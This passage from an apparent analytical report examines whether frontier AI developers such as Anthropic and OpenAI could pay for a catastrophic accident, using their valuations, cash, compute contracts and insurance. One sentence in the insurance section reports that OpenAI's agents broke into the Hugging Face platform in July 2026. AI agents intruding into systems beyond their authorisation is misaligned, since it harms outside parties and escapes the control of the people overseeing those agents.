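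| | 3 December 2026 | About $1.63 trillion, issued shares only | Stock market |
| xAI | May 2024 | $24 billion | Announced |
| | March 2025 | $80 billion | Announced, in its merger with the social network X |
| | February 2026 | $250 billion | Reported, in its sale to SpaceX |
| SpaceX, including xAI | June 2026 | $1.77 trillion | Offer price of its shares |
| Mistral | September 2025 | €11.7 billion | Announced |

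Anthropic overtook OpenAI for the first time in May 2026, when it raised $65 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026).

OpenAI's latest funding round reportedly values it at $1.25 trillion, below the $1.4 trillion it first sought. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI completes $11 billion portion of funding at $1.25 trillion value* reports that the company had raised $11 billion, after first seeking at least $30 billion and lowering its target when AI shares fell. Interfax-Ukraine, relaying CNBC, later put the amount raised at $15 billion. Both reports rely on unnamed sources. In March, OpenAI had raised $122 billion.

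xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is harder to value because SpaceX now owns it. SpaceX was worth $1.77 trillion at its IPO, according to tv3.lt's *„Claude“ kūrėja žengia į biržą*, but that figure also includes its rocket and satellite internet businesses. xAI was last valued separately at $250 billion, when SpaceX bought it.

Alphabet (which owns Google), Microsoft and Meta also develop advanced AI, and they have other large businesses that could help pay for an accident. At the end of 2025, Alphabet was worth about $3.8 trillion on the stock market, Microsoft about $3.6 trillion and Meta about $1.7 trillion. A year earlier, they were worth roughly $2.3 trillion, $3.1 trillion and $1.5 trillion.

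Microsoft also owned about 27% of OpenAI after a restructuring in October 2025. Limited liability would normally stop OpenAI's victims from claiming Microsoft's money.

The French developer Mistral is much smaller. If a government required every developer to deposit $20 billion, Anthropic could pay from its cash, but the deposit would exceed Mistral's entire value as of September 2025. Shavell's warning that minimum asset rules shut out smaller companies would apply to Mistral.

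### Why Anthropic was worth both $1.5 trillion and $2 trillion

Anthropic set its offer price at $83 a share on 18 November. The shares began trading on Nasdaq the next day at $111.50. News reports therefore used two prices, and they also counted the shares in two ways.

Google Finance's *Anthropic PBC (ANT) Stock Price & News* showed a market value of $1.27 trillion that day when the price was $96, which implies about 13.2 billion issued shares. Hindustan Times reported a value of about $1.5 trillion at the offer price, which implies about 18.1 billion shares, including employees' stock options and restricted shares. An option lets an employee buy a share at a fixed price, and restricted shares become fully the employee's only after conditions are met, such as a minimum time at the company.

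Multiplying each price by each count gives the following values. The December row also includes 147 million shares that Anthropic sold when the banks running the IPO used their option to buy more.

| Share price | Issued shares | Fully diluted |
|---|---|---|
| $83, offer price | $1.1 trillion | $1.5 trillion |
| $111.50, opening price | $1.5 trillion | $2.0 trillion |
| $97.17, first day's close | $1.3 trillion | $1.8 trillion |
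| $122.18, record on 3 December | $1.63 trillion | $2.2 trillion |

The $2 trillion in the headlines was Anthropic's fully diluted value at the opening price. The $1.5 trillion figure was usually its fully diluted value at the offer price, as in *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion, surpassing SpaceX's record debut* (Mascarenhas and Lipschultz). By coincidence, the issued shares were also worth about $1.5 trillion at the opening price.

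CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades* gives the latest figure, $1.63 trillion, which counts only issued shares. This is the right figure to compare with the market value of Alphabet or Microsoft, because listed companies' market values normally exclude unissued shares. Private valuations normally include them, so the $965 billion from May is best compared with the $1.5 trillion at the offer price. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) compares the $965 billion with $1.02 trillion, the value of only the issued shares at $78, which makes Anthropic's growth since May look much smaller than it was.

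The share price also moved a great deal in two weeks. It fell as low as $73.85 on 25 November, when the issued shares were worth about $990 billion, and then rose by 65% in eight days. A government that set a developer's deposit as a percentage of its market value would have to average that value over several months, or the amount due would depend heavily on the day chosen.

### Anthropic's cash

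Anthropic had to publish its accounts in its prospectus, which companies file with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public. It held $112.4 billion in cash and cash equivalents and $19.3 billion in short-term investments at 30 June 2026, according to a Wall Street Journal article in Mint. *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic’s business after IPO announcement* (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026) puts the total at about $132 billion. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) gives $122 billion, which looks like an error.

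The IPO then brought in much more. Anthropic had planned to sell 801 million shares, according to its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), but it offered 956.4 million, as Anthropic (2026) announced when it set the price. Existing shareholders sold another 23.6 million and kept the proceeds. The company also sold $26 billion of shares privately to seven businesses, which The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* lists as AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC.

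| Item | $ billion | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Cash and cash equivalents, 30 June 2026 | 112.4 | Filed accounts |
| Short-term investments, 30 June 2026 | 19.3 | Filed accounts |
| 956.4 million shares at $83 | 79.4 | Announced by Anthropic, before fees |
| Private placement | 26.0 | Announced by Anthropic, before fees |
| Sum | 237.1 | Arithmetic |
| 147 million extra shares at $83 | 12.2 | Announced by Anthropic, before fees |
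| Sum with the extra shares | 249.3 | Arithmetic |

Anthropic (2026) announced on 20 November that the banks had taken up all the extra shares. Ekonomist's *Dev halka arzın ardından gözler yapay zeka şirketinin hisselerinde* (2026) puts the company's total proceeds from the public offering at about $91.6 billion before fees, which matches the sum of the $79.4 billion and $12.2 billion in the table.

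Both sums add money Anthropic received in November to its balance from June, so neither is a balance the company has reported. They leave out the banks' fee of about $550 million and everything Anthropic earned or spent between those dates. The error from the summer months is probably small, since Anthropic still had about $132 billion at the end of September. Its spending in October and November is not yet public.

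UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* (2026) gives a higher figure for September, $146.6 billion, because it includes about $14.6 billion in unused bank credit lines. Anthropic might lose access to that credit after a disaster if the banks could refuse to lend.

Nearly all of the cash came from investors. Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion since its founding, and *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes that the company had spent very little of that money. According to Tully, operations brought in $3.93 billion in the first half of 2026, while capital spending took $482 million. The company also earned more than $1 billion in interest on its cash in those six months.

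At the end of June, Anthropic had more cash than any non-bank company except Google and Berkshire Hathaway, according to *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams, 2026). It could now easily pay the $20 billion liability that Trout (2025) thought many AI start-ups might not survive. The cash would be especially important in a catastrophe because Anthropic may not be able to insure against one, according to its prospectus.

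### Why a company with so much cash reports huge losses

Anthropic reported a net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026. Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (2026) gives net losses of $8.3 billion for 2024 and $41.9 billion for 2025. These are filed figures, but most of the 2026 loss was non-cash.

About $94.3 billion of it came from convertible notes and similar financing. A convertible note is a loan that the lender can exchange for shares. If a lender put in $1 billion and can now exchange its note for shares worth $5 billion, Anthropic has to record a $4 billion loss, even though it has paid nothing and its business has become more valuable.

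The operating result, which excludes these changes, better shows whether the business is using up its money. In the third quarter, Anthropic had revenue of $16.96 billion and an operating loss of $567 million, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). It made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter. Its operating loss for the nine months was about $1.3 billion, roughly 1% of the cash it held in September.

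OpenAI loses far more. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*, reports that OpenAI told investors its operating loss rose from $10.1 billion in the second quarter to $10.9 billion in the third. EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Adjusted Operating Loss Rises to About $10.9 Billion* (2026) explains that the $10.9 billion figure combines a profit margin reported by the Wall Street Journal with revenue of about $10 billion reported by Bloomberg. The figure excludes $2.6 billion of employee pay in shares. OpenAI has not filed public accounts that would let outsiders check these figures.

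Even OpenAI's revenue is uncertain. According to Landymore, the company put its annualised revenue at about $50 billion in October, $20 billion less than it had told investors a month earlier. Companies have some freedom in calculating annualised revenue because it is an estimate of a full year's sales from a shorter period.

### How much cash might OpenAI have?

Investors promised OpenAI $122 billion in its March funding round, but they did not pay it all at once, so the round does not show how much cash OpenAI holds. Amazon, for example, promised $50 billion but made $35 billion of that subject to conditions.

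If OpenAI had received the whole $122 billion and its cash spending matched its third-quarter adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion a quarter, the money would last a little under three years. It could last for more or less time than that, because the adjusted loss leaves out some costs and may include others that OpenAI did not pay in cash.

To set a sensible deposit for OpenAI, a regulator would need to see the company's bank balances, its debts and the conditions on its investors' promises, not just its valuation and press reports. OpenAI would have to disclose much of this in a prospectus, but it does not plan to list its shares before 2027.

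### Cash and capital spending at the listed groups

At the end of 2025 Alphabet had about $127 billion in cash and securities it could easily sell, Microsoft about $89 billion and Meta about $82 billion, according to their filed accounts. Anthropic therefore has more cash than some companies that are worth considerably more.

The publicly listed companies can replace their cash much faster. Alphabet made a profit of about $132 billion in 2025 and Meta about $60 billion, while Microsoft made about $102 billion in the year to June 2025. BP paid for its oil spill largely from profits over many years, and these companies could pay for a large liability the same way. Anthropic has made an operating profit in only one quarter.

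SpaceX raised $75 billion in its June IPO, and the total rose to $86 billion when its banks bought extra shares. It is spending heavily on equipment, so the proceeds are a poor indicator of how much cash it still has.

The largest technology groups are putting most of their spare cash into data centres. After first-quarter results, the Financial Times put the combined 2026 capital spending plans of Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta at about $725 billion, 77% more than the $410 billion they spent in 2025. The total is now higher, because in July Amazon raised its plan to about $220 billion and Alphabet to between $195 billion and $205 billion. These plans are the companies' forecasts, and they include spending unrelated to AI, such as on Amazon's warehouses.

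Capital spending is a poor measure of Anthropic's spending because the company rents most of its computers, and rent counts as an operating expense. Its compute and infrastructure expenses rose by $14.4 billion, or 329%, in the first nine months of 2026, which implies a total of about $18.8 billion. That nine-month total was nearly 40 times its capital spending in the first half of the year.

### What has Anthropic agreed to pay for computing?

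Published totals for Anthropic's computing contracts range from $441 billion to more than $900 billion. Anthropic blacked out the overall figure in its first public prospectus, on 26 October, according to International Business Times UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026). Journalists therefore added up the individual contracts, but did not all include the same ones.

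| Total | What it counts | How firm it is | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| $441 billion | Part of seven contracts worth $630 billion | Anthropic cannot cancel it | Journalist's calculation from the prospectus |
| More than $475 billion | Agreements for computing capacity, without chip leases | Mostly non-cancellable | Journalists' calculation from the prospectus |
| At least $518 billion | Expected spending over a decade | About 80% payable whatever happens | Reported, from an earlier confidential prospectus |
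| $542–567 billion | $417 billion of agreements, plus capacity reserved for 2028–31 | Mixed | Journalists' calculation from the prospectus |
| Up to $807 billion | The listed contracts at their highest value | Mixed | Journalists' calculation from the prospectus |
| $895.4 billion | All purchase commitments and leases | $213.8 billion conditional or open to termination | Filed on 2 November |
| $900.9 billion | The same, updated | Mixed | Filed on 10 November |

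Tully counted seven contracts worth $630 billion. His $441 billion figure covers the 70% by value that he found Anthropic could not cancel, and leaves out the other $189 billion. The New York Times tally by Muppidi and Hirsch adds up the maximum value of the contracts listed in the prospectus and comes to $807 billion, about $177 billion more than Tully's seven contracts. Anthropic's own total is another $94 billion higher and covers all its purchase commitments and leases, including some for things other than computing. These differences are approximate, because each count may treat the same contract differently.

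The $542–567 billion total in Forlini's *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026) does not fit into this sequence because it includes reserved capacity for Google chips. It consists of $417 billion in agreements and $125–150 billion of reserved capacity, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity* (2026). Anthropic leaves those chips out of its latest total of $895.4 billion, according to Infobae's *Anthropic se comprometió a gastar USD 895.000 millones en centros de datos* (2026). Including them would bring that total to more than $1 trillion.

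The best figure for everything Anthropic has agreed to is $900.9 billion, since it is the most recent and the company filed it with the regulator. The best figure for what Anthropic must pay is about $682 billion, which is the $895.4 billion minus the $213.8 billion that is conditional or open to termination. Some of the conditional deals depend on financing, buildings or government approvals that may never come.

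### Which contracts can Anthropic leave?

*Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that Anthropic must pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276.2 billion, whether or not it uses their computers. Google's minimum is $121.3 billion up to July 2033, Amazon's is $110.0 billion up to April 2036, and Microsoft's is $44.9 billion. Anthropic can cancel these agreements only if the supplier seriously breaches them. But it pays as the suppliers deliver the capacity, so if a data centre opens late, the payments are delayed too.

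The SpaceX contract is much less binding. It is worth up to $120.5 billion through 2029, but either company can end it with 90 days' notice from March 2027. Anthropic could therefore avoid most of this cost after a disaster. SpaceX could also withdraw the computers just when Anthropic needed revenue to pay the victims.

Infobae lists three other large suppliers. Broadcom is due about $161 billion for leased equipment, and two data centre companies, Nscale and Lambda, are due $44.6 billion and $41.3 billion.

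EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that $70.7 billion is due in the year to September 2027 and a total of $451.6 billion before the end of 2030. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was equivalent to about $68 billion a year, so without further growth, the first year's payments would exceed its revenue. After that, the payments average about $117 billion a year until the end of 2030. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) calculates a similar figure from five of the largest deals, which would cost about $103 billion a year once the suppliers had delivered everything.

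If an accident forced Anthropic to withdraw its models and it lost all its revenue, $249 billion would last about two and a half years, assuming it kept paying for every contract on schedule and had no other costs. It could cancel some contracts, and suppliers might agree to take less, but it would also have to pay staff, lawyers and victims. Unless the money for victims was held in a separate trust, they would have to compete for it with suppliers claiming on broken contracts.

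### A guarantee for the lenders

Some of Anthropic's lenders have protection in case it cannot pay. In October 2026 Bank of America, Citi, Morgan Stanley and the investment firm Blackstone agreed to a $63 billion deal to finance a new company that will buy chips and networking equipment from Broadcom and lease them to Anthropic. If Anthropic does not pay, the lenders can sell the equipment, and Broadcom has agreed to cover part of any loss.

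Broadcom would pay the difference between the sale price and 72.5% of the outstanding amount. If Anthropic defaulted with $50 billion outstanding and the equipment sold for $20 billion, Broadcom would owe $36.25 billion (72.5% of $50 billion) minus $20 billion, or $16.25 billion. The lenders would lose the remaining $13.75 billion. UA.News, citing Fortune, reports that Broadcom could owe at most about $43 billion.

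This is only a promise, and Broadcom's business might suffer in any crisis that ruined Anthropic. Still, the lenders would not finance the chips without some security, and they had the bargaining power to get it. The people an AI accident might harm have no contract with Anthropic that would let them demand similar security.

OpenAI's computing plans are on a similar scale, but the public figures are less reliable. In November 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, put its commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years. The Wall Street Journal article in Mint reports that in 2026 OpenAI raised its projected computing spending to about $750 billion through 2030. The two figures cover different periods, and a projection includes spending the company has not yet agreed to, so they do not show how much OpenAI would still owe if it stopped growing.

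## What cover do AI developers have today?

OpenAI reportedly has insurance for up to about $300 million of AI-related claims. Insurers offer $500 million of cover for a single nuclear site and about $3 billion for a single ship. Anthropic told investors in October 2026 that it might be unable to insure some AI liabilities. Both companies would have to pay any very large claim mainly from their own money.

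### OpenAI's insurance

The $300 million figure for OpenAI's cover comes from people who spoke to the Financial Times in October 2025, as relayed in The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*. The insurance broker Aon helped arrange the cover, which is for emerging AI risks, according to Liberal.gr's *Η Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη πιέζει τους τεχνολογικούς κολοσσούς να «οχυρωθούν»*. OpenAI also has ordinary business insurance. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, repeated the figure in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), but OpenAI may have bought more cover since the original report.

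OpenAI had also considered insuring itself with investors' money. It had raised nearly $60 billion by then, though much of that depended on a planned restructuring. Among other options, it discussed setting up a captive, an insurance company that a business owns and funds to cover its own risks. Microsoft, Meta and Google have used captives for liabilities such as cyberattacks.

A captive insurer would hold the money in a separate company, which might protect the money from OpenAI's other creditors. But the captive could pay out only what OpenAI had put in, unless it bought reinsurance. It would therefore work more like a trust than ordinary insurance.

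### Anthropic's warning to investors

Anthropic warned in its IPO prospectus that its current insurance policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" (Zeballos-Roig, 2026). It also said that it might not find cover for some AI liabilities on reasonable terms, "or at all", according to National Law Review. It warned that no single insurer, "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", may have the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

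Companies selling shares to the public have a legal reason to list every danger they can think of, because shareholders will find it harder to sue over a risk they were told about. The warning also includes no estimate of how large a catastrophe might be, and neither CBS News nor National Law Review reports the limits of Anthropic's policies.

People who sell insurance also describe a shortage of cover for AI developers. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, told the Wall Street Journal that the biggest AI companies would buy billions of dollars of cover and could afford it, but that it "just doesn't exist on planet Earth" (*AI runs into its next big obstacle*, republished by Hindustan Times). Lewin-Smith has a commercial interest in drawing attention to the gap, but brokers who don't specialise in AI also told the newspaper that capacity was too small.

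Anthropic has also taken on some of its customers' risks. *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that the prospectus discloses uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover somebody else's loss. ConductAtlas, a website that records companies' terms of service, reproduces an indemnity that Anthropic gives paying customers. If someone sues a customer for infringing their intellectual property through authorised use of Claude, Anthropic will defend the customer and pay any judgment, or any settlement that Anthropic has approved.

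Anthropic's indemnity protects its customers from copyright and similar claims, but it does not cover people injured in an accident. It could even leave less money to compensate them, since one court ruling against Claude's training data might lead many customers to claim from Anthropic at the same time.

### Who paid for the copyright settlement?

Anthropic's largest known payment for harm to outsiders is a $1.5 billion settlement, plus interest, with authors who said it had infringed their copyright by using their books to train its models. A US district court approved the settlement in July 2026. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Book Settlement Leaves A Wider Copyright Fight Ahead* reports that Anthropic paid $300 million in 2025 and, at the end of June 2026, recorded the other $1.2 billion as a current liability, which is a debt a company expects to pay within about a year. Recording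 a liability does not set cash aside, so the $1.2 billion was still only promised.

Sellers writes that Anthropic's insurance "didn't fully pay" for the settlement, so insurers may have paid most of it, a little or nothing. The Decoder reported in 2025 that Anthropic was using its own money to help fund the settlement, and CSIS treats the whole sum as coming from the company.

Anthropic could pay the authors' $1.5 billion settlement without insurance, because it was only about 1% of the company's cash and short-term investments in mid-2026. But the settlement was five times OpenAI's reported cover, and it came from a single case in which nobody was physically hurt. Music publishers, Canadian authors, news publishers and Reddit are also suing Anthropic. The company disputes their claims and has not estimated what they might cost in total.

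### Why insurers hold back

Insurers often judge a new kind of risk by the Berliner criteria, nine conditions that make a risk insurable. CSIS concludes that generative AI clearly fails three of them: insurers cannot put a limit on the largest possible loss, do not know how often losses will happen, and know much less than their customers about how the customers use AI.

Insurers usually start with past claims when they set a premium. There are few for AI, and the technology changes so quickly that claims from 2024 may be a poor guide to 2027. The number of US lawsuits over generative AI grew by 137% between 2024 and 2025, but RAND's *How Insurers Are Responding to AI Risks* (2026) finds that most of the litigation concerns intellectual property, while misinformation is the most common type of AI incident. Insurers can learn little from copyright cases about the likely cost of other harms,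 such as an AI-assisted attack on a hospital.

Even good data would not solve the problem of one model failing in many places at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, and each has a 1% chance per year of losing $10 million to an AI error. The insurer should expect about ten losses a year, or about $100 million. If the companies' errors are independent, the insurer will have more than 20 losses in a year less than once every 500 years, so $200 million is nearly always enough to cover a year's losses.

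If all 1,000 companies use the same model, and it has a 1% chance per year of failing for all of them at once, the expected cost is still $100 million a year. But the insurer pays nothing in most years and owes $10 billion in about one year in 100, which would bankrupt an insurer that had kept $200 million ready.

Kevin Kalinich of Aon told the Financial Times that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million from one company, according to AI Central's *The coverage gap*. But they fear a fault in a widely used model that produces thousands of claims at once. Many of those claims could be lawsuits against the model's developer.

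It is also unclear who would be legally liable. US law largely protects websites from liability for what their users post, but this may not help AI companies much because their models help create the content. Insurance coverage is uncertain too. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, Mondaq's *When AI Goes Off-Script* pointed out that existing cyber policies, which were written with human hackers and human mistakes in mind, do not make clear whether they cover damage by an AI agent acting on its own.

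Finally, insurers often cannot see which models a customer runs, what it uses them for, or whether its safety controls exist. Shavell warned that in this situation the premium gives the customer no reason to be careful. CSIS considers insurers' lack of information the most important failure and proposes licensing independent organisations to check customers' controls.

### Insurers are writing AI out of ordinary policies

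Most insurance policies do not mention AI. Aon estimates that these "silent" policies cover more than 90% of insured AI risks, according to Hindustan Times. Because insurers could have to pay for AI losses they never priced, many have asked US state regulators for permission to exclude those losses.

By mid-2026, insurers had filed 2,369 generative-AI exclusions for general liability policies across 49 states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. That is about 48 per state. An insurer usually files separately in each state, so there are fewer insurers than filings. CSIS counts more than 60 insurers that filed for AI exclusions in 2026, and cites an April news report that regulators had approved more than 80% of requests from subsidiaries of large insurers.

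Many insurers use standard policy wording drafted by the company Verisk. Verisk's broadest exclusion for generative AI, available since January 2026, removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury" (which includes defamation) arising from the technology (National Law Review's *The New AI Coverage Fight*). A narrower version removes cover only for personal and advertising injury.

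The broad version leaves a gap in cover for the most serious accidents. Cyber insurance usually excludes bodily injury and physical damage, according to Digi24's *Avertismentul Anthropic*, which relays a CNBC report. If an AI agent disabled a hospital's computers and patients died, a cyber policy might pay to restore the data but not to compensate the families. That compensation would more likely come from general liability insurance, unless the insurer had added the exclusion.

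Insurers do not have to use the exclusions they file, so the number of filings shows what they are preparing for rather than how much cover they have already withdrawn. AIG, one of the largest US insurers, told the Illinois regulator that it had no plans to introduce its exclusion but wanted the option to do so later. Bloomberg Law describes the rollout of exclusions so far as limited. Marsh, the world's largest insurance broker, has told insurers that excluding AI would be a step backwards and that it will advise clients to look elsewhere if they do.

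### What the new AI policies offer

A few insurers now sell policies specifically for AI. The reinsurer Munich Re covers errors by AI models up to $50 million, and CSIS puts the usual limit at $25 million to $50 million per customer. A developer would need 400 policies of $50 million each to reach Trout's $20 billion ceiling for commercial insurance.

These policies also have gaps. Some cover only models that the customer has listed, and only for their stated uses, according to Bloomberg Law. Others exclude "black-box" systems that the customer cannot explain. That exclusion could be a serious problem for a frontier developer, since Anthropic itself says that developers cannot fully control what their models do.

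A small policy may still be useful, because insurers often test the AI system before covering it. Hindustan Times describes such policies as a way for AI companies to reassure regulators and investors that an outsider has examined the risk and is willing to risk money on it. But an insurer that can lose at most $50 million has good reason to look for errors that would cost that much, and much less reason to look for potential catastrophes, because a catastrophe would cost it no more.

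### How much money do insurers have?

Insurers have far more capital than they are willing to risk on one AI developer. Aon estimates that reinsurers worldwide had about $715 billion of capital at the end of 2024. US property and casualty insurers had roughly $1.1 trillion. The two figures overlap because some groups do both kinds of business.

Trout's $20 billion is less than 3% of the reinsurers' capital. Reinsurers cannot put much more of their capital behind one company because they also need it to cover hurricanes, earthquakes and ordinary claims. A $100 billion AI loss would use up about 14% of that capital, even if every reinsurer in the world had agreed to share the loss.

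Insurers specialising in AI told the Wall Street Journal that the biggest developers are already building up potential liabilities in the tens of billions of dollars, and perhaps the hundreds of billions. These are rough guesses from people who sell AI insurance. If the higher guess is right, the insurance industry's total capital might in theory cover the loss, but no group of insurers would sensibly agree to insure it.

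### Does the law require any cover?

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. It does not require developers to post a bond, buy insurance or prove that they could pay for harm. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also relies on disclosure and fines. By contrast, the operator of a US hazardous-waste site must carry at least $1 million in liability cover for a single sudden accident.

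The EU's AI Act requires insurance from the outside bodies that certify high-risk AI systems, but not from the companies that develop the models. In 2020 the European Parliament called for a law requiring operators of high-risk AI to carry liability insurance, with compensation for deaths and injuries capped at €2 million. The European Commission proposed a liability directive in 2022 that did not require insurance, then withdrew it in 2025.

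Competing AI proposals in the US Congress are unlikely to advance soon, according to Mondaq's *AI Regulation In Insurance*, and who should pay for harm from frontier AI remains unsettled. Some people in government and the industry oppose shielding developers from liability because they think the threat of lawsuits makes developers more careful.

David Sacks, a venture capitalist on a White House AI task force, has suggested that insurance could help enforce the industry's voluntary agreement on safety controls. If staff had reported a safety problem internally under the agreement, an insurer could sometimes refuse to cover the company's directors and officers, who might then have to pay claims themselves. This would give executives a personal financial stake in safety, but it would also remove insurance money that claimants might have collected. It might also discourage companies from putting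 safety problems in writing.

CSIS wants Congress to prepare a scheme modelled on Price-Anderson, in which the federal government would cover catastrophic AI losses beyond what private insurers can bear. Victims could be paid even if the developer went bankrupt. But unless the government charged developers for this cover, they would be getting, at taxpayers' expense, insurance that private insurers will not sell.

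## How do the record sums compare with the size of AI developers?

Insurers will cover only a small part of what a frontier developer might owe, so a large assurance would have to come mainly from the developer's own money. BP's $20 billion trust equals only 1.6% of OpenAI's valuation and 1.2% of Anthropic's, but it is about 8% of Anthropic's cash and more than the $15 billion OpenAI has reportedly raised in its latest funding round.

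The table compares each record sum with OpenAI's valuation of $1.25 trillion, Anthropic's market value of $1.63 trillion on 3 December 2026, Anthropic's cash of about $249 billion, and the combined 2026 capital spending of Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta, taken as $730 billion. The spending figure is the midpoint of the $720–740 billion range that Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, gets by adding up the four companies' October forecasts. EconoTimes' *Four Tech Giants Forecast Up to $740 Billion in 2026 Capital Spending* (2026) gives the same range. The four companies' spending averages $2 billion a day, so the BP trust equals ten days of their spending.

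| Sum | $ billion | % of OpenAI's valuation | % of Anthropic's valuation | % of Anthropic's cash | % of yearly capital spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posted by many companies | | | | | |
| Initial margin at clearing houses | 2,121 | 170 | 130 | 852 | 291 |
| US nuclear decommissioning funds | 95.5 | 7.6 | 5.9 | 38 | 13 |
| Posted by or for one company | | | | | |
| EDF's dedicated assets | 46 | 3.7 | 2.8 | 18 | 6.3 |
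| UK Nuclear Liabilities Fund | 27 | 2.2 | 1.7 | 11 | 3.7 |
| Constellation's decommissioning funds | 20.5 | 1.6 | 1.3 | 8.2 | 2.8 |
| BP's trust | 20 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 8.0 | 2.7 |
| Apple's escrow fund | 16.6 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 6.7 | 2.3 |
| Philip Morris's appeal bond | 6.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 2.7 | 0.9 |
| PG&E's first payment to the Wildfire Fund | 4.8 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 1.9 | 0.7 |
| Liability insurance for one nuclear site | 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.2 | 0.07 |
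| Promised | | | | | |
| J&J's funding agreement | 61.5 | 4.9 | 3.8 | 25 | 8.4 |
| US nuclear owners' retrospective premiums | 15.8 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 6.3 | 2.2 |
| Paid | | | | | |
| US tobacco settlement, over 25 years | 200 | 16 | 12 | 80 | 27 |
| TEPCO, with state money | 67–91 | 5.4–7.3 | 4.1–5.6 | 27–37 | 9–12 |
| BP, by the end of 2025 | 60 | 4.8 | 3.7 | 24 | 8.2 |

The dollar figures for EDF and the UK fund assume $1.16 to the euro and $1.30 to the pound. The figure for Anthropic's cash is also an estimate, which adds the money from the November listing to the June balance. Mint's *Anthropic has more cash than Nvidia and Apple combined* reports a balance of $131.7 billion on 30 June. The percentages would nearly double if measured against that balance alone, and BP's trust would be 15% of it.

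For pooled sums, it is fairer to compare one member's share than the whole pool. A nuclear company with 20 reactors could owe $3.3 billion for one accident, which is about 0.2% of Anthropic's value.

The percentages also depend on the date. In early 2024, $20 billion was more than Anthropic's entire valuation. It was about 11% of the valuation by September 2025 and 1.2% by December 2026. A law that fixed the amount at $20 billion in 2024 would therefore have required an impossible sum at first and a small one less than three years later.

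### What if the sums grew with the company?

Another way to compare is to take the share of its value that each earlier company put up and apply it to OpenAI and Anthropic.

| Precedent | Share of the company's value | Same share of OpenAI | Same share of Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple's escrow fund, 2018 | About 1.7% | $21 billion | $28 billion |
| BP's trust, before the spill | 10.6% ($20 billion of $189 billion) | $132 billion | $172 billion |
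| J&J's promise, 2021 | 15.4% ($61.5 billion of $400 billion) | $192 billion | $251 billion |
| Constellation's funds, mid-2026 | 20.9% ($20.5 billion of $98 billion) | $261 billion | $341 billion |

The largest result is about twelve times the smallest. Constellation's share is a poor guide to what a developer could post, because electricity customers supplied much of the money and the funds grew for decades. Anthropic would need about $92 billion more than its estimated cash to match that share. J&J only made a promise and withdrew half of the backing within two years.

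BP's share is more useful because BP used its own money and the trust covered harm to outsiders. But BP agreed to it after the harm, under heavy government pressure, and paid in instalments. The share shows roughly how much of its value a rich and profitable company can give up in a crisis. No government has obtained a comparable share in advance for an uncertain harm. Apple, which was about the same size as today's AI developers, put up a much smaller share and could pay it easily.

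The result also changes when the sums are scaled by profit. BP's trust equalled 1.2 times its 2009 profit of $16.8 billion. The same multiple of Alphabet's 2025 profit would be about $157 billion. Anthropic made an operating loss of about $1.3 billion in the first nine months of 2026, so its equivalent would be zero. BP paid for most of the spill out of later profits, which seriously weakens the case for applying BP's percentage to a company that has barely begun to make a profit.

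### A valuation is not money in the bank

OpenAI could in theory raise $20 billion by selling new shares worth 1.6% of its valuation, but it struggled to raise that much in November 2026, even for a purpose investors generally like. Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026) reports that the company cut its target to between $15 billion and $20 billion. Two investors told Reuters that it had first sought a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to CNA's *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says*. Even if the round reaches the top of the new range, a deposit the size of BP's would use up all the money raised.

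A valuation can also fall quickly. CNA reports that Anthropic's shares reached $115.10 on their first day of trading and fell to $73.85 six days later. This 36% drop, worth more than $500 billion, happened without an accident. If Anthropic lost 55% of its value after a disaster, as BP did, its valuation would fall from $1.63 trillion to about $730 billion. A $172 billion trust would then equal almost a quarter of the company's value, and selling shares to pay for it would cost existing shareholders far more than it would today.

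Other AI companies might not be able to help, because AI shares often fall together. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic shares fall over 10% as its total raise hits $119.5bn*, describes Anthropic's second day of trading as part of a wider AI sell-off. A few weeks earlier, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Alphabet together lost nearly $900 billion in market value after publishing their results, according to a Financial Times report cited in Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*.

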